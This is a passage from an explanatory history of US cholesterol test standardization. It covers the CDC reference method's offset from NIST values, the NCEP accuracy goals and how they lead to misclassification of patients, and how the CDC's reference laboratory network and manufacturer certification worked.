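| Primary reference material | Pure cholesterol, sold as Standard Reference Material 911 | NIST |
| Reference method | The CDC's version of Abell–Kendall | CDC |
| Secondary reference materials | Serum with cholesterol values assigned by the definitive or reference method | NIST and CDC |
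| Routine methods | Commercial instruments, reagents and calibrators | Manufacturers and ordinary laboratories |
| Patients' results | Values in mg/dL that doctors compare with the cut-offs | Ordinary laboratories |

Chemists can weigh pure cholesterol, so they know the amount without relying on a cholesterol test. The serum materials show how the other substances in serum affect a test's results, if the materials are commutable.

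Myers and colleagues describe two links between the top of the hierarchy and the CDC: the pure cholesterol, and periodic comparisons of the reference and definitive methods. Both were necessary because calibrating with pure cholesterol gives the CDC and NIST the same standard, but their methods can still give different results for the same serum.

### Why the reference method reads about 1.5% high

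*A Comparison of Results for Cholesterol in Human Serum* (1990), by Ellerbe, Myers, Cooper and colleagues from both agencies, reports that the two methods gave the same values for solutions of pure cholesterol, but that the reference method averaged 1.6% higher on serum.

If the CDC had misjudged the strength of its standard or misread the color, the results for pure solutions would have disagreed too. The researchers found the difference in fresh, frozen and freeze-dried serum, so processing did not cause it either. They concluded that some substance in serum that they had not yet identified was raising the reference method's result.

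*Factors influencing the accuracy of the national reference system* (1991), by Bernert, Akins, Cooper and colleagues at the CDC, examined the causes of the difference in one well-studied serum, NIST's Standard Reference Material 909. More than half of the difference came from other sterols that the reference method counts as cholesterol: precursors, from which the body makes cholesterol, and phytosterols, which come from plants in the diet. Perhaps as much as 20% came from 7-hydroxycholesterol, an oxidized form of cholesterol that also produces color. Most of the 7-hydroxycholesterol seemed to be in the serum already, not a product of the potassium hydroxide treatment. Impurities in the cholesterol standard and unsplit esters contributed very little.

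For a serum that reads about 200 mg/dL, the total difference is about 3.2 mg/dL. Precursors and plant sterols would account for more than 1.6 mg/dL of that, and 7-hydroxycholesterol for up to 0.6 mg/dL. Some of the difference remains unexplained, but it was now clear that precursors and plant sterols were the main cause.

Later estimates were similar. NIST's *Certificate of Analysis Standard Reference Material 1951a*, first issued in 1997, lists values by both methods for two pools of frozen human serum.

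| Pool | Definitive method (NIST) | Reference method (CDC) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 182.15 ± 0.45 mg/dL | 184.30 ± 0.40 mg/dL | +1.2% |
| Level II | 276.67 ± 0.55 mg/dL | 280.39 ± 0.60 mg/dL | +1.3% |

The margins are much smaller than the gaps between the values, so random error cannot explain the difference. GAO and Myers and colleagues both put the offset at about 1.5%, slightly below Miida's rounder figure of 2%. In 2011 the CDC's own mass spectrometric method, described in *Proposed serum cholesterol reference measurement procedure by gas chromatography-isotope dilution mass spectrometry*, still differed from Abell–Kendall by 1.6%.

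### The case for keeping the offset

Both research teams recommended keeping the method. Ellerbe and colleagues called the difference "clinically insignificant at present" in their 1990 comparison. Bernert and colleagues stressed that it was consistent from one serum to another as well as small. Consistency matters more than size here because a chemist can correct for a constant bias. If a method reads 1.6% high on every sample, dividing its results by 1.016 converts them to the definitive scale, and two patients' results remain comparable. A method that read 3% high on one patient and 3% low on the next would be a poor reference, even if its average bias were zero.

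The second reason was continuity with the medical evidence. According to NIST's certificate, most heart disease studies funded by the National Institutes of Health over the previous 30 years had traced their cholesterol values to the CDC, so the cut-offs already included the offset. Moving laboratories to the definitive scale without changing the cut-offs would have reclassified everyone with results from 200 to just over 203 mg/dL. Based on US survey data for 1988–94, that is about 3% of men, assuming results in that range are as common as results just below 200.

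The alternative was to adopt the more accurate scale and lower the cut-offs to match, from 200 and 240 to about 197 and 236. In principle, every patient would have stayed in the same class, so the change would have done very little to improve classification. Doctors would have had to learn new numbers just as a national campaign was teaching them the old ones. During the changeover, any laboratory or doctor who had changed only the scale or only the cut-offs would have misclassified some patients. Researchers would also have had to convert decades of published results before comparing them with new ones.

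### The case against

The most practical objection is that the CDC method puts more specific tests at a disadvantage. An instrument that measured only cholesterol, with perfect accuracy, would show a bias of −1.6% against the CDC's values, more than half of the 3% that the national goals allow. To remove this bias, the manufacturer would have to label its calibrator so that the instrument reads too high. A less specific test that picked up the same other sterols as the CDC method would need no adjustment.

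Adjusting the calibrator also works only on average. The excess depends on a person's level of other sterols, which need not rise and fall with cholesterol. Someone with unusually high plant sterols would get a larger excess from the reference method than from an instrument that does not detect them, and no single calibrator value could make the two methods agree for everyone. Bernert and colleagues found the offset consistent among their samples, which suggests that large differences of this kind are uncommon but does not rule them out for individual patients.

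A scale tied to a procedure can change when the procedure does. Boerma reports that the reference center adopted an improved extraction in the 1970s, after comparisons had put Abell results about 1% too low. If the new extraction raised later results by 1%, cholesterol values from before and after the change were not on quite the same scale. At 240 mg/dL the shift would be 2.4 mg/dL, not much smaller than the offset that the CDC later kept for continuity. The findings are also hard to reconcile, because a method that was 1% low and then rose by 1% should have matched mass spectrometry, yet by 1990 it was 1.6% high. The early comparisons may have used a flawed standard, as the Karolinska chemists did, or the new extraction may have raised results by more than intended. Either way, later results probably matched the scale of the older heart studies only to within a percent or two.

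Despite these objections, keeping the method was justified as long as its main purpose was to classify patients as above or below 200 and 240. Some routine tests differed by 5% or more, compared with an error of a percent or two in the link to the old studies, and changing the scale would not have reduced those differences. The objections would matter more if the purpose depended on the true amount of cholesterol, or in a country whose medical evidence came from another scale.

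In its certificate, NIST gives both the CDC value and its own for each pool of serum and explains why they probably differ. It also advises manufacturers which to use. For products sold in the United States, NIST and the College of American Pathologists expected most manufacturers to want the CDC values, 184.30 and 280.39, "and NOT the NIST definitive method values at this time".

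## 1985–1992: the national goals of 3% bias and 3% scatter

The reference method gave the United States an agreed cholesterol scale, but it did not set how far an ordinary laboratory's results could differ from it. The WHO limits applied to research laboratories in the CDC's program. Hospitals and doctors' offices got their first specific criteria in 1988, as Myers and colleagues write, largely because of a health campaign.

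### A number that people carried with them

Few Americans knew their cholesterol number when NCEP began telling them to learn it. In a 1988 survey cited in *The impact of office cholesterol testing* (1991), half of the respondents said they had been tested, 29% said they had been told the result, and 13% knew their level. The 1988 treatment guidelines "created a minor sensation", according to CAP Today's *One year later, cholesterol guidelines sinking in*. By 1991, GAO reports, 64% of adults in the median state had been tested in the past five years, and 17% had been told by a health professional that their cholesterol was high.

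People could now get a test at a health fair, a shopping mall or work, and then another from their doctor. Suppose a woman's true level is 205 mg/dL. An analyzer that reads 10% high gives her about 226, and a hospital instrument that reads 5% low gives her 195. The first result is "borderline-high" and the second "desirable", and she may well credit her diet for the apparent drop. Such disagreements were easy to miss when patients relied on one doctor and one laboratory. In 1987 newspapers and magazines began criticizing cholesterol testing, and GAO later said that a national campaign to lower cholesterol is credible only if the tests are accurate across all the devices and settings that people use.

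### What the laboratory panel found

While one panel of the National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP) was writing the treatment guidelines, its Laboratory Standardization Panel examined the tests. That panel's first report, *Current status of blood cholesterol measurement in clinical laboratories* (1988), concluded that "considerable inaccuracy in cholesterol testing exists".

Much of the evidence came from the College of American Pathologists' survey (the CAP survey), which sends the same samples to thousands of laboratories. GAO takes from the panel's report a between-laboratory CV of 6.2% for 1986. For a sample at 240 mg/dL, this means that about 95% of laboratories would report something between 211 and 269. When a single laboratory measured the same material repeatedly, its results had a CV of about 3.5% in 1985. These two figures give a rough idea of how large the laboratories'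 individual biases were. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the spread of the biases was about

√(6.2² − 3.5²) ≈ 5.1%

If the biases followed a bell curve centered on the reference value, about 56% of laboratories were more than 3% off, and a third were more than 5% off. Both shares may be too high, because the survey used processed serum and some of the apparent bias was probably matrix effect. But most of the survey's subscribers were hospital laboratories, and small laboratories may have done worse.

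*Factors related to accuracy* (1991) describes a test of such small laboratories. In October 1988 researchers mailed a specimen with a known value to 131 family practice offices in Iowa, and 122 sent back a result. Of these results, 80% were within 10% of the true value and 93% were within 15%. Eight offices missed by more than 15%, which would be more than 30 mg/dL at a true level of 200 mg/dL. Because each office received only one specimen, the researchers could not tell whether an office had a lasting bias or had made a one-time error.

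The panel set interim limits of 5% for bias, measured against the Abell–Kendall method, and 5% for scatter (Koch, Hassemer and colleagues, 1988, *Testing Cholesterol Accuracy*). Both were to fall to 3% by 1992.

### The 1990 recommendations

The panel's second report, the National Cholesterol Education Program's *Recommendations for improving cholesterol measurement* (1990), was more extensive and covered how laboratories could reach the goals. According to GAO, it advised them to use only test systems with calibration linked to the National Reference System for Cholesterol, join an outside testing scheme, compare results with other laboratories, and monitor their work with quality-control samples. It also advised that patients keep to their usual diet and a stable weight for at least two weeks before a test.

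The CDC explained in 1994 that a laboratory can control scatter through its own quality-control program, but controlling bias requires it to improve its calibration and verify that its results are traceable to the reference system.

The goals were voluntary, although a federal health objective called for at least 90% of laboratories to meet the accuracy standard by 2000. The legal requirement was looser. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a 1988 law, a laboratory's result on a test sample had to fall within 10% of the target. A laboratory with a bias of 6% and a CV of 2% would meet this requirement about 98% of the time, even though its bias was twice the panel's limit.

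### How 3% and 3% become 8.9%

A doctor who receives one result wants to know how far off it could be. The panel's answer combines the two goals into a total error:

Total error = bias + 1.96 × CV = 3 + 1.96 × 3 = 8.88, or about 8.9%

For a sample with a true value of 200 mg/dL, the allowed range is 182.2 to 217.8. The multiplier 1.96 assumes that random errors follow a bell curve. The formula also assumes that the bias is the same for every patient, although other substances in a patient's blood may raise or lower the result. The formula leaves out the patient's own day-to-day variation.

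According to GAO, the goal means that 95 of 100 repeated results should fall inside the range. The formula allows slightly more error than that. If a test reads exactly 3% high with a CV of 3%, 2.5% of its results will exceed the upper limit and almost none will fall below the lower one, which is nearly four standard deviations away, so about 97.5% will be inside. To set limits that contained 95% of this test's results, the panel would have needed a multiplier of 1.645, which gives a total error of 7.9%.

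The origin of the earlier interim goal for total error, 14.2%, is less clear. Koch and colleagues report limits of 5% for bias and 5% for scatter, which give 5 + 1.96 × 5 = 14.8% by the same formula. Doubling the square root of the sum of their squares gives 14.1%, which is closer, but the same method would give 8.5% for the later goals instead of 8.9%. The panel may have combined the interim figures slightly differently or started from unrounded ones.

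A test can also meet a single limit on total error while missing one of the 3% goals. A test with no bias and a CV of 4.5% stays within 8.9%, and so does a test with a bias of 6% and a CV of 1.4%. *Simultaneous point‐of‐care testing of blood lipid profile and glucose* evaluated a small analyzer with a bias of −0.4% and a CV of 3.6% for total cholesterol, and judged its total error of 6.6% acceptable even though the scatter was above 3%. The 6.6% is too low, because the paper seems to have subtracted the size of the bias instead of adding it. The correct figure is about 7.5%, which is still within the total error goal.

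The trade-off between bias and scatter matters a great deal for patients. CAP's calculation that a 9% bias puts 34% of people in the wrong class also covered smaller errors and combinations of bias and scatter. Its formula multiplies the CV by 2 instead of 1.96.

| Total error | People in the wrong class if the error is all bias | People in the wrong class if bias and CV are equal |
|---|---|---|
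| 3% | 11% | 4% (1% each) |
| 6% | 22% | 9% (2% each) |
| 9% | 34% | 13% (3% each) |

Each 1% of bias misclassifies roughly 3.7% of people. For a test with 3% bias and 3% scatter, eliminating the scatter would reduce misclassification only from 13% to 11%. Eliminating the bias instead would reduce it to about 9%, because random errors with a CV of 3% have an average size of about 2.4%, and 2.4 × 3.7 is about 9. The remaining errors would also move some people into a higher class and others into a lower one, whereas a positive bias moves everyone it misclassifies into a higher class.

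### A patient at 232 mg/dL

The effect on one person depends on how close that person is to a cut-off. If a man's true cholesterol is 232 mg/dL, which is "borderline-high", and the laboratory has 3% scatter and no bias, the standard deviation of his results is 0.03 × 232, or about 7 mg/dL. A reading of 240 is 8 mg/dL above his true value, or 1.15 standard deviations, so the chance of a reading of 240 or higher is about 12.5%.

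If the laboratory also reads 3% high, his results center on 239 instead of 232. He then needs an upward error of only 1 mg/dL to reach 240, and his chance of a "high" result rises to about 44%. In a laboratory that reads 3% low, his results center on 225 and the chance is only about 1%. His chance varies this much even though all three laboratories meet the national goals.

His cholesterol also varies from day to day, with an average within-person CV of 6.1%. Combined with the 3% laboratory scatter, this gives a total CV of √(3² + 6.1²), or 6.8%, so a single result has a standard deviation of about 16 mg/dL. The table shows his chance of being classed as "high" when his usual level is 232.

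| Result used | No bias | Bias of +3% |
|---|---|---|
| One result, laboratory scatter only | 12.5% | 44% |
| One visit, with biological variation | 31% | 47% |
| Average of two visits | 24% | 46% |
| Average of ten visits | 5% | 42% |

In an accurate laboratory, biological variation causes most misclassifications, and the second visit that NCEP recommended prevents some of them. In the biased laboratory, a second visit barely helps. Even after ten visits, the man would have a 42% chance of being put in the wrong class, because his average would approach 239, the laboratory's biased value for him. For someone whose usual level is 235, extra visits would make misclassification more likely, because the average would approach 242.

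At these levels of variation, about 18% of patients like this man would have two results far enough apart to need NCEP's third test, even though nothing had gone wrong in the laboratory. The third test reduces the effect of an unusual day, but it doesn't correct bias.

### Could laboratories meet the goals?

Large laboratory instruments could meet the goals, at least under good conditions. Koch and colleagues examined several common laboratory instruments in 1988, when the 5% limits were in force. Myers and colleagues describe a study in which several commercial systems met NCEP's criteria when researchers compared them with the reference method on patient samples. The same systems differed significantly from the reference method on control products, calibrators and reference materials because of matrix effects.

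Scatter was within reach too. The typical within-laboratory CV of 3.5% in 1985 had to fall by only about a seventh.

The small machines that brought testing to the public had more trouble meeting the goals. In Kaufman and colleagues' 1990 comparison, two of the five desk-top analyzers met both goals under tight control. GAO also reports that none of the five screening devices in a 1993 study by Miller and colleagues met the recommendations. The Abbott Vision, one of the two analyzers that had met both goals in 1990, read 3.6% high on plasma from a vein and 8.4% high on blood from a fingertip. Health fairs often used fingertip blood, so a machine that nearly met the bias goal on plasma from a vein could miss it by a wide margin there.

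A test can have a small average bias and still give inaccurate results for many patients. When researchers compared results for 100 patients from the AccuMeter, a home cholesterol test, with those of a CDC-standardized laboratory, the kit's average bias was within 3%. But high and low errors had partly canceled out. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was more than 5%, and 18 to 20% of results were outside the 8.9% limit. The kit's CV on pooled serum was 4.5 to 5.8%. The Food and Drug Administration still cleared it, because the law required only that it be substantially equivalent to an analyzer already on the market.

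### Medical need or what instruments could do

Koch and colleagues wrote that testing should be as accurate and precise "as is medically necessary". Chemists had tried for years to turn that principle into a number, and the limits they proposed differed by a factor of more than six. Boerma collected the proposals in 1979. Barnett reasoned from medical significance and allowed a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL at a level of about 250 mg/dL, or 8%. Cotlove allowed half of the biological variation and arrived at 17 mg/dL, while Steele used the same rule and got 13 mg/dL. Eilers set a goal of 3 mg/dL for scatter within a laboratory, and Boerma singled out this proposal for taking individual variation into account.

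One rule from Boerma's collection does lead to the panel's figure for scatter. A conference in Aspen had recommended that a laboratory's CV be no more than half of the within-person CV. Smith and colleagues estimated the within-person CV at 6.1% in a 1993 review, and half of that is 3.05%. A laboratory at that limit raises the total variation in a patient's results by only about 12%, from 6.1% to 6.8%, so reducing scatter further would bring little benefit. The review came too late for the panel to have used it, but many of the studies it pooled were older. The goal for scatter therefore has a reasonable medical basis, whether or not the panel arrived at it this way.

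Bias has no such natural stopping point. In CAP's calculation, the number of misclassified people rises steadily as bias increases from zero. On medical grounds alone, 2% would be a better goal than 3%, and 1% better still. But when 14 laboratories copied the reference method, two of them had biases between 1.5% and 3%, so the panel could hardly demand much better from routine instruments several steps further down the chain. The limit fell from 5% in 1988 to 3% in 1992 because the panel expected laboratories to improve. The cut-offs were the same in both years, and a patient at 232 was just as easy to misclassify. The 3% goal for bias therefore looks like a judgment about what laboratories could achieve within a few years, set as low as seemed realistic because less bias was medically better.

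### Whether the goals were strict enough

Later assessments disagree, mainly because they count different errors. Caudill, Cooper and colleagues judged the goals adequate in *Assessment of current National Cholesterol Education Program guidelines* (1998). They counted a patient as misclassified only if the true level was desirable and the reported one high-risk, or the reverse. They found that a laboratory meeting the goals and measuring at least four quality-control samples in each run would have a more than 90% chance of classifying patients correctly. This held even if the test later developed a larger bias or more scatter, because quality control would usually detect a large error.

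Their definition leaves out most of the mistakes in CAP's table. Suppose a patient's usual level is 199 and the laboratory is at both limits, reading 3% high with 3% scatter. Including biological variation, a single result has about a 0.6% chance of reaching 240 and about a 64% chance of reaching 200, which would change the patient's classification from "desirable" to "borderline-high" or worse. Caudill and colleagues' test is suited to checking whether a healthy person might be put on drugs, or a person at high risk might be sent home reassured. It is much less informative about the much larger group near one of the cut-offs, for whom even a "borderline-high" result could lead to further tests and a diet.

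CAP counted every change of class, and in 2012 it suggested that laboratories exceed the official minimum standard. It proposed voluntary grades for total error: "acceptable" from 6 to 9%, "good" from 3 to 6% and "excellent" below 3%. It noted that an "excellent" test would misclassify only 4% of people, but that figure applies to a test with a bias and a CV of 1% each. A test with no scatter and a bias just under 3% would earn the same grade and misclassify nearly 11%, so a laboratory that wants to protect patients near the cut-offs needs a separate, tighter limit on bias.

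## 1989–2000: copying the reference method into a network of laboratories

NCEP wanted every clinical laboratory to be able to trace its cholesterol results to the CDC's reference method. But the CDC had only one lipid reference laboratory, and Myers and colleagues put the number of US testing sites at about 157,000. If each site had sent six patient specimens for comparison once, CDC chemists would have had to hydrolyze, extract and evaporate 942,000 specimens.

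Mailing out processed serum with known values would have been much less work, but matrix effects made it unreliable. Suppose a freeze-dried calibrator is correctly labeled 200 mg/dL, but an instrument reads it as 190. If a technician adjusts the instrument to read 200 for this calibrator, every patient's result rises by about 5%.

The CDC's first network plan still relied partly on such materials. According to *An approach to accurate and precise lipid measurements*, the network would assign values to every commercial lot of calibrators and control materials, and would also measure fresh specimens for manufacturers and clinical laboratories. By 2000 Myers and colleagues called processed materials "no longer valid" for making patients' results accurate. They treated comparisons on fresh patient specimens as a solution only until commutable materials were available.

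The CDC decided to work mainly through manufacturers because fresh specimens were practical only if far fewer organizations had to send them. Checking each of the 166 test systems on the CDC's 1994 list once, with 40 specimens, would take 6,640 specimens, less than 1% of the number needed to check every testing site. Correcting one manufacturer's calibrator would also improve results in every laboratory that used it.

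The CDC set up the Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network (CRMLN) in 1989 to add capacity for this work. The goal was to "clone" the reference method, as Myers and colleagues put it, so that a specimen would give the same result in Seattle or St. Louis as at the CDC. Laboratories with good methods of their own could also have added capacity, but their results would not have been on a single scale. A laboratory using mass spectrometry, for example, would have gotten results about 1.6% lower than one using Abell–Kendall, and manufacturers would have adjusted their calibrators differently depending on which laboratory they used.

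### Choosing and training the members

The network began with nine US laboratories. All had experience with the reference method, either from the 14-laboratory study or from the Lipid Research Clinics Program. A CDC notice of March 1994 lists nine US members:

- the public health laboratories of Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and New York
- laboratories at the University of Minnesota and at Washington University in St. Louis
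- Northwest Lipid Research Laboratories and the Pacific Biometrics Research Foundation, both in Seattle
- the Cleveland Clinic
- a federal nutrition research center at Tufts University in Boston

The Wisconsin laboratory had also run the 1960s survey of ordinary laboratories.

Laboratories abroad soon wanted to join. Each needed a written statement from its government or a national professional society that its country would recognize it as a lipid reference laboratory. By March 1994 laboratories in Rotterdam, Osaka, Glasgow and Vancouver had joined, and the CDC was still standardizing laboratories in Milan and in Nancy, France. In 2000 the foreign members were the first four and laboratories in Milan and La Plata, Argentina.

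Meanwhile, five US laboratories left the network and one joined, so by 2000 only five of its 11 members were American. Myers and colleagues don't explain the departures, but they mention that the network required a substantial commitment from each laboratory's institution.

A written procedure alone was not enough, so CDC staff trained members on site, held meetings and conference calls, and audited how each laboratory carried out the method. Instruments and equipment had to meet written specifications. A laboratory could use its own equipment or procedure only if the substitute performed comparably to the CDC's.

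The founders already knew the method and had help from the people who ran it, so their success is not evidence that an average hospital laboratory could have copied it.

### A tighter limit for bias than for scatter

A candidate laboratory had to complete two parts of the Lipid Standardization Program, the CDC's long-running program for research laboratories, and then meet stricter limits on bias and scatter before it could measure specimens for others. Myers and colleagues call the initial limits "arbitrary". The CDC based them on its experience with the method and on the 14-laboratory study, in which 12 laboratories had come within 1.5% of the CDC's values. In March 1993 the CDC tightened the bias limit to 1%, alongside a 2% limit on the CV.

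The difference comes from how the network used its measurements. It judged a clinical laboratory by splitting patient specimens between that laboratory and one member of the network. In *Certification of cholesterol measurements by the national reference method laboratory network* (1992), Bennett and colleagues simulated this process on a computer, with random errors, to see how often it would lead to a wrong decision. Bias in the network laboratory strongly affected the program's accuracy, while scatter had less effect. They warned that wrong decisions might limit the program's usefulness unless the network tightly controlled its own bias.

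For example, suppose a network laboratory reads 2% high, and two hospitals ask it to check whether they meet the national goal of 3%.

| Hospital's true bias | Apparent bias if the network laboratory reads 2% high | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.5% | about +2.5% | Pass | Fail |
| −1.5% | about −3.5% | Fail | Pass |

If the network laboratory reads only 1% high, the first hospital appears 3.5% off and fails, and the second appears 2.5% off and passes. A 1% error can still cause a wrong decision, but only for hospitals with a true bias between about 2% and 4%.

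Measuring more specimens averages out the network laboratory's scatter but not its bias. If a laboratory has a CV of 2%, the standard error of its average is 2%/√12, or about 0.6%, for 12 independent measurements and about 0.2% for 80. The CDC could therefore allow more scatter than bias.

A large network could not cancel out one member's bias either, because each comparison used a single laboratory, not the group's average. Two members at opposite ends of the 1% limit would differ by 2% on the same specimen, which is two thirds of the national limit for bias. The members' performance gave the CDC another reason to tighten the limit, because it indicated that they could meet a stricter one.

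### Monthly samples

The CDC tested each member every month on serum samples whose values the member did not know. From 1991 to 1998, the CDC supplied the samples for two months of each quarter, sending frozen serum from pools it had prepared to last about two years. For the third month, one member, in rotation, prepared the samples from the blood of fasting, healthy donors. This serum was never more than three or four months old.

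Each monthly set contained samples at three cholesterol concentrations. A laboratory measured each sample twice in each of four runs, preferably with no more than two runs in a week, for a total of 24 measurements. In 1995 the CDC cut the runs from four to two. In 1998 it dropped the samples prepared by members, and from 1999 a contractor, Solomon Park Research Laboratories, made all the samples.

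The test depended on the accuracy of the CDC's own values. For each of its pools, the CDC laboratory made four measurements in each of 12 runs, or 48 in all. For samples prepared by members, it made four measurements in each of four runs, or 16.

Spreading the measurements over many runs matters as much as their total number. A run has its own calibration, and an error in that calibration affects every measurement in the run. In an invented example, results have a CV of 0.5% within a run, and the runs themselves also vary with a CV of 0.5%. The standard error of the average is then

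√(0.5²/number of runs + 0.5²/number of measurements)

| Measurements | Runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 0.16% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.28% |
| 48 | 1 | 0.51% |

Forty-eight measurements in a single run would give a less certain value than 16 spread over four runs. With a limit of 1%, an error of 0.5% in the target could easily make an accurate laboratory fail.

The monthly test had limits. Members didn't know the values of the test samples, but they knew which samples they were, so staff may have taken more care with them than with a manufacturer's specimens. The test samples also had no visible cloudiness or pigment from broken red blood cells, both of which sometimes appear in patients' specimens.

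### Quality control in every run

A monthly test can miss a bad run between tests, so each laboratory also measured quality-control serum with every batch of specimens. Until 1992, the laboratories used their own quality-control materials and rules. Following the lesson of the Lipid Research Clinics Program, the CDC then began supplying them all with the same two frozen pools of human serum, one at 155–180 mg/dL and the other at 260–280 mg/dL.

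A laboratory measured the two pools repeatedly to learn how much its own results normally varied, and set its control limits accordingly. If a later run gave a control result outside the 99% limits, the laboratory could not accept the run.

This rule alone would have been easier on less precise laboratories, which would have set wider limits and rejected fewer runs. The CDC therefore also set network-wide maximum limits, based on every member's data. For one pool at 157 mg/dL, it calculated these limits from 50 runs in each laboratory. Myers and colleagues found that laboratories whose own limits were wider than the network's maximum were more likely to fail the monthly test.

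The control results also helped chemists locate the source of a problem. If duplicate measurements in the same run disagreed, the cause was probably something that varied from tube to tube, such as pipetting. If duplicates agreed but the average changed from one run to the next, the cause was more likely the calibration, the reagent or the temperature.

When a control pool was running out, the CDC sent its replacement early enough for members to measure both in the same runs. New limits took effect once most laboratories had at least 25 runs on the new pool. This let a laboratory tell whether a change in its control results came from the new serum or from its own work.

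### Suspension and return

A member that missed the limits had to stop measuring specimens for others, unless the miss was an isolated one.

| Result of the monthly test | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One pool outside the limits | The CDC issues a caution |
| Two pools outside the limits in the same month | The laboratory stops its reference services at once |
| At least one pool outside the limits in two of three consecutive months | The laboratory stops its reference services at once |
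| Poor performance for more than three months | The CDC advises the laboratory to become inactive until it has performed acceptably for three months |

The rules gave laboratories some protection against bad luck. A laboratory that missed the limits on 3% of pools at random would have a month with at least one miss about once a year, but would have to suspend its services only about once every five years.

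After a suspension, the CDC and the laboratory looked for the cause. They reviewed the quality-control results, compared the two laboratories on fresh-frozen samples and audited the method closely. The CDC also sent six frozen check samples, which the laboratory measured twice in each of four runs, for a total of 48 measurements. Members' measurements typically had low scatter, so this was enough to detect a 1% difference from the CDC. Even at a CV of 2%, the average of 48 independent measurements would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.6%. If the results differed from the CDC's values by more than 1%, the CDC sent another six samples, and kept doing so until the laboratory improved.

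### How closely the copies matched the CDC

Myers and colleagues report 1,530 monthly results from December 1995 to February 2000, each from one laboratory measuring one pool. That is an average of ten laboratories each measuring three pools a month for 51 months. The mean bias was 0.01%, and the standard deviation of the biases was 0.45%.

| Position among the 1,530 results | Bias from the CDC | Difference at 240 mg/dL |
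|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −0.7% | −1.7 mg/dL |
| 25th percentile | −0.2% | −0.5 mg/dL |
| Median | 0.0% | 0 mg/dL |
| 75th percentile | +0.3% | +0.7 mg/dL |
| 95th percentile | +0.7% | +1.7 mg/dL |

The narrow spread is better evidence than the mean that the laboratories copied the method well, because two laboratories at +3% and −3% would also average zero. Members met the bias limit 97% of the time and the CV limit 99% of the time, with an average CV of 0.33%. The 97% figure is consistent with the spread, since a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.45% has about 2.6% of its values more than 1% from zero. In the earlier 14-laboratory study, by contrast, eight laboratories had an average bias of 1% or more.

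Some of the improvement may have come from the change in membership. If the weaker laboratories were among those that left, the remaining members would have had better results even if no laboratory had improved. The network's rules were meant to have that effect, since manufacturers needed accurate measurements from the laboratories still offering them. But this selection makes the results a poor guide to how many laboratories that try to copy the method will succeed.

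The figures measure agreement with the CDC, not with the true value. The reference method gave results 1.6% higher than mass spectrometry, and members inherited that difference. They also used CDC serum to standardize their work, so if the CDC's scale had slowly drifted, theirs could have drifted with it and the monthly biases would have stayed near zero. Detecting such drift required the CDC's periodic comparisons with NIST.

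None of the 1,530 results came from a hospital's routine instrument. An analyzer that read 10% high in 1995 could have kept doing so even while every network member matched the CDC. The network's measurements could affect patients only if they led manufacturers and laboratories to correct their calibration.

### Osaka and the later network

The Osaka laboratory shows that a copy can stay accurate for a long time. It ran the Abell–Kendall method for 22 years, and in 619 comparisons its results followed this line:

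Osaka result = 1.000 × CDC result + 0.032

The slope of 1.000 means a given difference between two samples was the same size in both laboratories, and the small constant means Osaka's results were neither high nor low overall. Errors could have canceled out over the years without changing the line, but they would have scattered the results around it, and there was very little scatter. The squared correlation was 1.000 to three decimals, so at least 0.9995. If the samples' cholesterol values had a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL, the typical distance from the line was at most about 1.1 mg/dL, or roughly half a percent.

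Osaka was one of the network's most successful members, and some others have had more trouble. The CDC now tests members twice a year and has halved the CV limit to 1%, but kept the bias limit at 1%. CDC's *Procedures for Joining CRMLN* requires a new laboratory to pass two consecutive tests.

CDC's *Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network (CRMLN) Member Certification Status* (2023) gives the results for seven laboratories that used Abell–Kendall for total cholesterol between January 2020 and July 2023. They passed 45 of 53 tests, or 85%. The Osaka and Vancouver laboratories passed all eight of theirs, while the laboratory in La Plata passed four of eight and failed three in a row in 2022 and early 2023. The 85% is not directly comparable with the 97% of the 1990s, because it counts whole tests instead of single pools and includes the stricter CV limit. La Plata had been a member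 since at least 2000, so long experience with the method did not guarantee passing.

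## 1989 onward: certifying manufacturers and laboratories on fresh patient blood

To certify a commercial cholesterol test, its manufacturer and a network laboratory measured the same fresh patient specimens. The difference between their results was the test's bias. Chemists call this a **split-sample comparison**. Clinical laboratories could do a shorter version.

Tetrault, Miller and Chinchilli (1990) studied a regional program in Virginia in *Regional interlaboratory standardization of determinations of cholesterol, high-density lipoprotein cholesterol, and triglycerides*. They found that frozen pools of human serum had matrix biases above 3% for cholesterol in seven of 11 laboratories. That effect alone exceeded the total bias the national goals allowed. They concluded that comparisons between laboratories needed freshly collected, never-frozen serum.

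### What a manufacturer had to do

CDC's *Total Cholesterol Certification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2004) describes the full test. The manufacturer collected blood from at least 40 people, and usually a few more in case of accidents, to fill these quotas:

| Cholesterol | Share of specimens | Number out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 120–180 mg/dL | 20% | 8 |
| 181–220 mg/dL | 30% | 12 |
| 221–260 mg/dL | 30% | 12 |
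| 261–400 mg/dL | 20% | 8 |

Three fifths of the specimens were therefore within about 20 mg/dL of the 200 or 240 cut-off. The test then had five steps.

1. The manufacturer separated the serum from the blood cells within two hours. It left out specimens with jaundice, pigment from broken red cells or very high triglycerides, another blood fat.
2. Within two days of collecting a specimen, it began measuring it on the system under test. It spread the specimens over 20 runs, two to a run, and recalibrated the system for each run. It measured the two specimens in the order A, B, B, A, so that a gradual drift during the run would affect both about equally.
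3. In every run it also measured a control serum once. The 20 control results gave the system's CV.
4. It froze a portion of each specimen and sent the frozen portions to a network laboratory, together with its own results.
5. The network laboratory measured each portion twice by Abell–Kendall, over at least three runs, and calculated the bias.

Freezing mattered less at the network laboratory because the Abell–Kendall method separates the cholesterol from most of the rest of the serum before measuring it. The network laboratory could not start until it had the manufacturer's results, so the manufacturer could not drop or adjust a result after seeing the reference value.

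The manufacturer had to follow the same instructions it gave its customers, without in-house changes. But the CDC also wanted the instrument in "peak operating condition", so the comparison measured what a system could do at its best.

In 2004 the comparison cost $5,000. Once the network laboratory had measured the specimens, it charged $125 to evaluate another instrument or reagent on the same set, so a manufacturer could certify a range of products at little extra cost.

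### The pass marks

CDC lists several limits, and a system had to meet all of them.

| What the network calculated | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average bias | 3% in either direction |
| Bias at 200 and at 240 mg/dL, from a straight line fitted to the results | 3% in either direction |
| Average size of the differences, ignoring their direction | 3% |
| CV of the control serum | 3% |
| Squared correlation with the reference method | Above 0.975 |
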